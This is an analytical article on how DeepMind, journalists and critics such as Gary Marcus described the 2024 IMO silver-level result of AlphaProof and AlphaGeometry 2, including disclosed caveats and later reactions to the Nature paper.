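Most journalists reported the score accurately in July 2024, but some gave readers a poor idea of how the systems had achieved it. A few writers, including a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrongly said the systems had "won" silver. DeepMind disclosed the human translation and the days of computing in its first announcement, but not in the parts people are most likely to read.

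### Where DeepMind put the caveats

Google DeepMind titled its announcement with the phrase "silver-medal standard". The third paragraph, which introduces the two systems, claims "the same level as a silver medalist", and a chart further down places the 28 points among the human medallists' scores. The title, the opening and the chart leave out the translation and the solving time. Both caveats appear in the eighth paragraph, shortly before the total score.

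Both caveats were on DeepMind's page from the start, although DeepMind edited it in November 2025 to point readers to the Nature paper. On the day of the announcement, the technology news site Ars Technica published *Google claims math breakthrough with proof-solving AI models* (2024), which attributed both caveats to Google.

The announcement was also misleading when it said that "AlphaProof generates solution candidates and then proves or disproves them". Gemini proposed the candidate answers, and AlphaProof only tested them. The sentence is defensible if "AlphaProof" means the whole chain of programs, but the announcement describes AlphaProof as a system for proving statements in Lean. The only hint of Gemini's role is in the acknowledgements, where DeepMind thanked Alex Davies and Daniel Zheng for leading work on "informal systems such as final answer determination". Scientific American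 quoted the misleading sentence in full.

### What the press reported

Ars Technica was the most sceptical of the larger outlets. It attributed the claim of a breakthrough to Google in its headline and warned in its first paragraph that "the claims aren't as clear-cut as they seem". The New York Times took the opposite tone in Siobhan Roberts's *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof* (2024), which opens with DeepMind's researchers banging a ceremonial gong. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) is a short summary of DeepMind's press briefing.

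| Source | Description of the result | Human translation of the contest problems | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "the same level as a silver medalist" | 8th paragraph | 8th paragraph |
| Ars Technica | "a score equivalent to a silver medal" | 6th paragraph | 5th paragraph |
| Scientific American | "the level of a silver medalist" | 6th paragraph | 7th paragraph |
| The New York Times | "the level of a silver medalist" | Only a hint in a picture caption | 12th paragraph |
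| Axios | "on par with silver medalists" | Not mentioned | Halfway through, with a mistake |

All four outlets described a silver-level score and reported that some solutions took days. None wrote that an AI had won a medal. Their coverage of the human translation was weaker. Roberts never explained it in her article, and the caption mentions only that AlphaGeometry 2 received a "formalized statement" of its problem. Axios reported that Gemini had translated a million practice problems into Lean, but not that people had translated the contest problems. Many readers would have concluded that the system could read the contest paper without human help.

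Axios mistakenly reported that AlphaProof had solved one of its three problems in minutes. It also reported that AlphaGeometry 2 had needed 19 seconds for the geometry problem. DeepMind's wording contributed to the mistake, because the announcement didn't say which problem had been solved "within minutes".

Scientific American covered both caveats well, although late in the article. It also suggested that the systems might have failed the combinatorics problems because they are hard to translate into Lean. That was a reasonable guess, since DeepMind's experts did struggle to state P5. But translation is probably not the main reason, because AlphaProof was just as weak on past combinatorics problems that were already in Lean.

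Ars Technica gave the caveats the most space, in a section headed "Limitations", but presented them as Gowers's corrections to Google's claims. Google had already disclosed both the human translation and the days of computing. Gowers added a more precise time, over 60 hours for some problems, and objected that students would also have done better with that long. Ars Technica also wrote that people had done the "autoformalization", which is a contradiction because the word refers to translation by a machine.

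The New York Times headline is the hardest of the four to defend. In the article itself, Gowers says there is "quite a long way to go" before computers can do research-level mathematics. Roberts may not have chosen the headline, and she calls the piece "Hello, AlphaProof!" in her own list of articles.

DeepMind's staff were also more enthusiastic in interviews than the company was in writing. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, told Roberts that the result was a "phase transition" in the use of AI in mathematics. David Silver, who led its reinforcement learning work, called it a "step-change in the history of mathematics". But Axios reported that Silver also told journalists the systems weren't yet adding to mathematical knowledge and couldn't prove open research problems.

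### How a silver standard became a silver medal

Some writers reported the score as a medal. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer…* begins by saying that two systems "won silver medals" at the IMO. Neither system entered the contest, and only their combined score was in the silver range. AlphaProof's three solutions were worth 21 points, one below the silver cutoff, and AlphaGeometry 2's single solution was worth 7, below the bronze cutoff of 16.

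Kevin Buzzard wrote on his blog, the Xena Project, in August 2025 that "silver medal standard" had become "got a silver medal". Careful writers made the same slip. Three days after the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote of DeepMind's "Silver-medal winning work" in an essay that complained about the human translation. A year later Willison wrote that DeepMind had "achieved a silver medal", although he then quoted DeepMind's caveats.

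The difference matters because a reader who hears that an AI won silver will assume that it read the same paper as the students, finished in nine hours and had its work marked by the official coordinators. None of this was true of the systems that scored the 28 points. "Silver-level score" at least leaves open how they earned them.

Even the publisher of the Nature paper credited the result imprecisely. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by attributing the "silver medal-worthy performance" to AlphaProof and mentions the geometry system only two paragraphs later. It omits both the days of computing and the people who translated the contest problems. DeepMind's own announcement, sixteen months earlier, gave more detail about the conditions.

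### What DeepMind disclosed, and when

| Detail | Where DeepMind disclosed it |
|---|---|
| People translated the contest problems | Announcement, July 2024 |
| Solutions took up to three days | Announcement, July 2024 |
| A separate system solved the geometry problem | Announcement, July 2024 |
| AlphaProof trained on variants of the contest problems during the contest | Announcement, July 2024 |
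| Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days | Nature paper, November 2025 |
| Gemini supplied 500 candidate answers per problem | Nature paper, November 2025 |
| Experts failed to state P5 in Lean within the first day | Nature paper, November 2025 |
| An automatic translator also succeeded on P1, P2 and P6 in a side experiment | Nature paper, November 2025 |
| Training took about 180,000 TPU-days, including the translation of practice problems | Nature paper, November 2025 |
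| Computing used for the contest problems | Neither |

DeepMind disclosed the two main caveats in its first announcement, ahead of the score, so the accusation that it hid them is wrong. Critics can fairly complain that it left them out of the headline and the chart, the parts most likely to spread. The omission from the chart is worse because the chart compares the systems directly with students who worked under different conditions.

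The last row shows a more serious gap. Silver told Roberts that speed is "really just a matter of how much compute power" one is prepared to use. If so, readers need to know the number of chips to judge the three days, because three days on a hundred chips would be a very different result from three days on ten thousand. DeepMind has not published that number for the contest.

The sixteen-month wait also meant that critics in 2024 had to form their views without some details that would have helped DeepMind's case, especially the side experiment with the automatic translator. Those details came out in November 2025.

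### Marcus liked the design and objected to the translation

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks can't reason reliably by themselves. But in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) called the result one of the few AI reports that had excited him that year.

Marcus thinks the deepest weakness of language models is that they predict likely words and have no built-in way to check whether the result is true. He therefore wants to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, as in logic, to form larger "neurosymbolic" systems. Both of DeepMind's systems fit this description, because a language model proposes a step or an extra point and a rule-based program works out whether it leads to a proof. Marcus saw this as a "powerful proof of concept" and as evidence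 against Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks who had been dismissive of the approach.

Marcus also found "a serious shortcoming". Trained people had translated every problem for the systems, which he called "a kind of cheat on the input", and he didn't consider an AI autonomous if it needed people for that. It reminded him of a demonstration by the computer scientist Doug Lenat, whose symbolic system interpreted *Romeo and Juliet* impressively once people had translated the material for it. Marcus didn't mention the solving time.

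Marcus was right about autonomy, since DeepMind's automatic translator was still too unreliable to replace the experts. But "cheat" is too strong, because DeepMind was open about the translation and the Lean statements didn't contain the solutions. He didn't claim that people had solved any part of the problems, and there is no good evidence that they did.

Marcus returned to the subject with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, in *AlphaGeometry2* (2025). They objected to the title of DeepMind's February 2025 paper on the geometry system, which claimed "gold-medalist performance". AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, or 84%, slightly above the average of 81.8% for human gold medallists. But Davis and Marcus pointed out that people had translated those problems, which gave the system "an unfair start". An AI translator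 had translated only 30 of the 50, so a fully automatic system could have solved 60% at most.

This is a stronger argument than the one about cheating because it quantifies the help. A score of 60% is below the 67.8% that the average silver medallist achieves on geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues' figure of 33 successful translations would raise the maximum to 66%, which is still below silver. The calculation assumes that reading the problem should count as part of the test. For students it hardly does, since they get the paper in a language they know, and Gowers and Myers weren't much concerned about it either. The 84% is more useful for judging how good the system was at geometry, while the lower figure is more relevant to whether a machine can take the exam by itself.

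Davis and Marcus also objected that AlphaGeometry 2's language can't express many simple geometry problems that never come up at the IMO, a limit that better translation wouldn't remove. They therefore called the title of a Nature podcast, "This AI Just Figured Out Geometry", "simply false", though they found the system very impressive.

After the 2025 contest, Davis and Marcus wrote again, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), that the 2024 version had needed "manually preprocessed" questions and had exceeded the four-and-a-half-hour limit. Both points are correct, except that AlphaGeometry 2 finished its one problem well within the limit. Davis and Marcus accepted that the 2025 systems were significant progress.

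Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's model complicate Marcus's larger argument. Both reached gold in plain English, without Lean to check their steps, so this contest did not require a symbolic checker. Davis and Marcus noted that OpenAI described its system as a language model predicting the next word, but its odd writing style made them suspect it was more than a standard language model.

Their post also quotes the response of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, to the 2025 announcements. He wrote that people should be wary of comparing AI models with each other or with human contestants unless someone other than the competing teams chooses the test conditions. DeepMind's 2024 test would fail that standard too, because the company picked the judges and decided how long the systems could run, even if it reported this openly afterwards.

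### Reactions to the Nature paper

By November 2025 the caveats were much more prominent. The Nature paper's abstract mentions the several days of computation in the same sentence as the silver-level score. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* collected comments from five Spanish academics. Marta Macho-Stadler, a mathematician at the University of the Basque Country, noted that the system took much longer than a human participant could have. Ramón López de Mántaras, a veteran AI researcher, called the result excellent but stressed the "considerable human expertise" needed for formalization and the enormous computing power. He worried that other scientists couldn't afford to reproduce such work.

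The five disagreed about whether the system had shown any ingenuity. Clara Grima, a mathematician at the University of Seville, argued that solving Olympiad problems shows that an AI can be clever, because the problems require little background knowledge and a great deal of cleverness. Macho-Stadler regarded creativity as a human capacity. Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist at the University of Valladolid, was the least impressed and called the work "acceptable". He believed that such systems succeed by slightly modifying exercises in a vast database and are likely to fail on problems unlike any in it.

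P6 is a good test of Calonge's view, and it counts against it. Almost none of the contestants solved the problem, although they had also trained on past problems, so slightly changing a familiar exercise was probably not enough. AlphaProof did make small changes, but it made them to the new problem itself and had to find its own proofs of the variants. Axios reports that Gowers was surprised by AlphaProof's ability to find what he called "a magic key" to a problem, though he said understanding how it did so would take more research.

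All of these critics saw some merit in the result. Even Calonge considered the paper commendable, and Marcus and Gowers, who raised the main objections in July 2024, were both impressed. The sceptics have been better at describing the result than at forecasting what would follow. López de Mántaras saw no sign that AI would reach advanced mathematical research in the short or even the medium term. Within nine months, OpenAI's unreleased model had solved its ten research problems.
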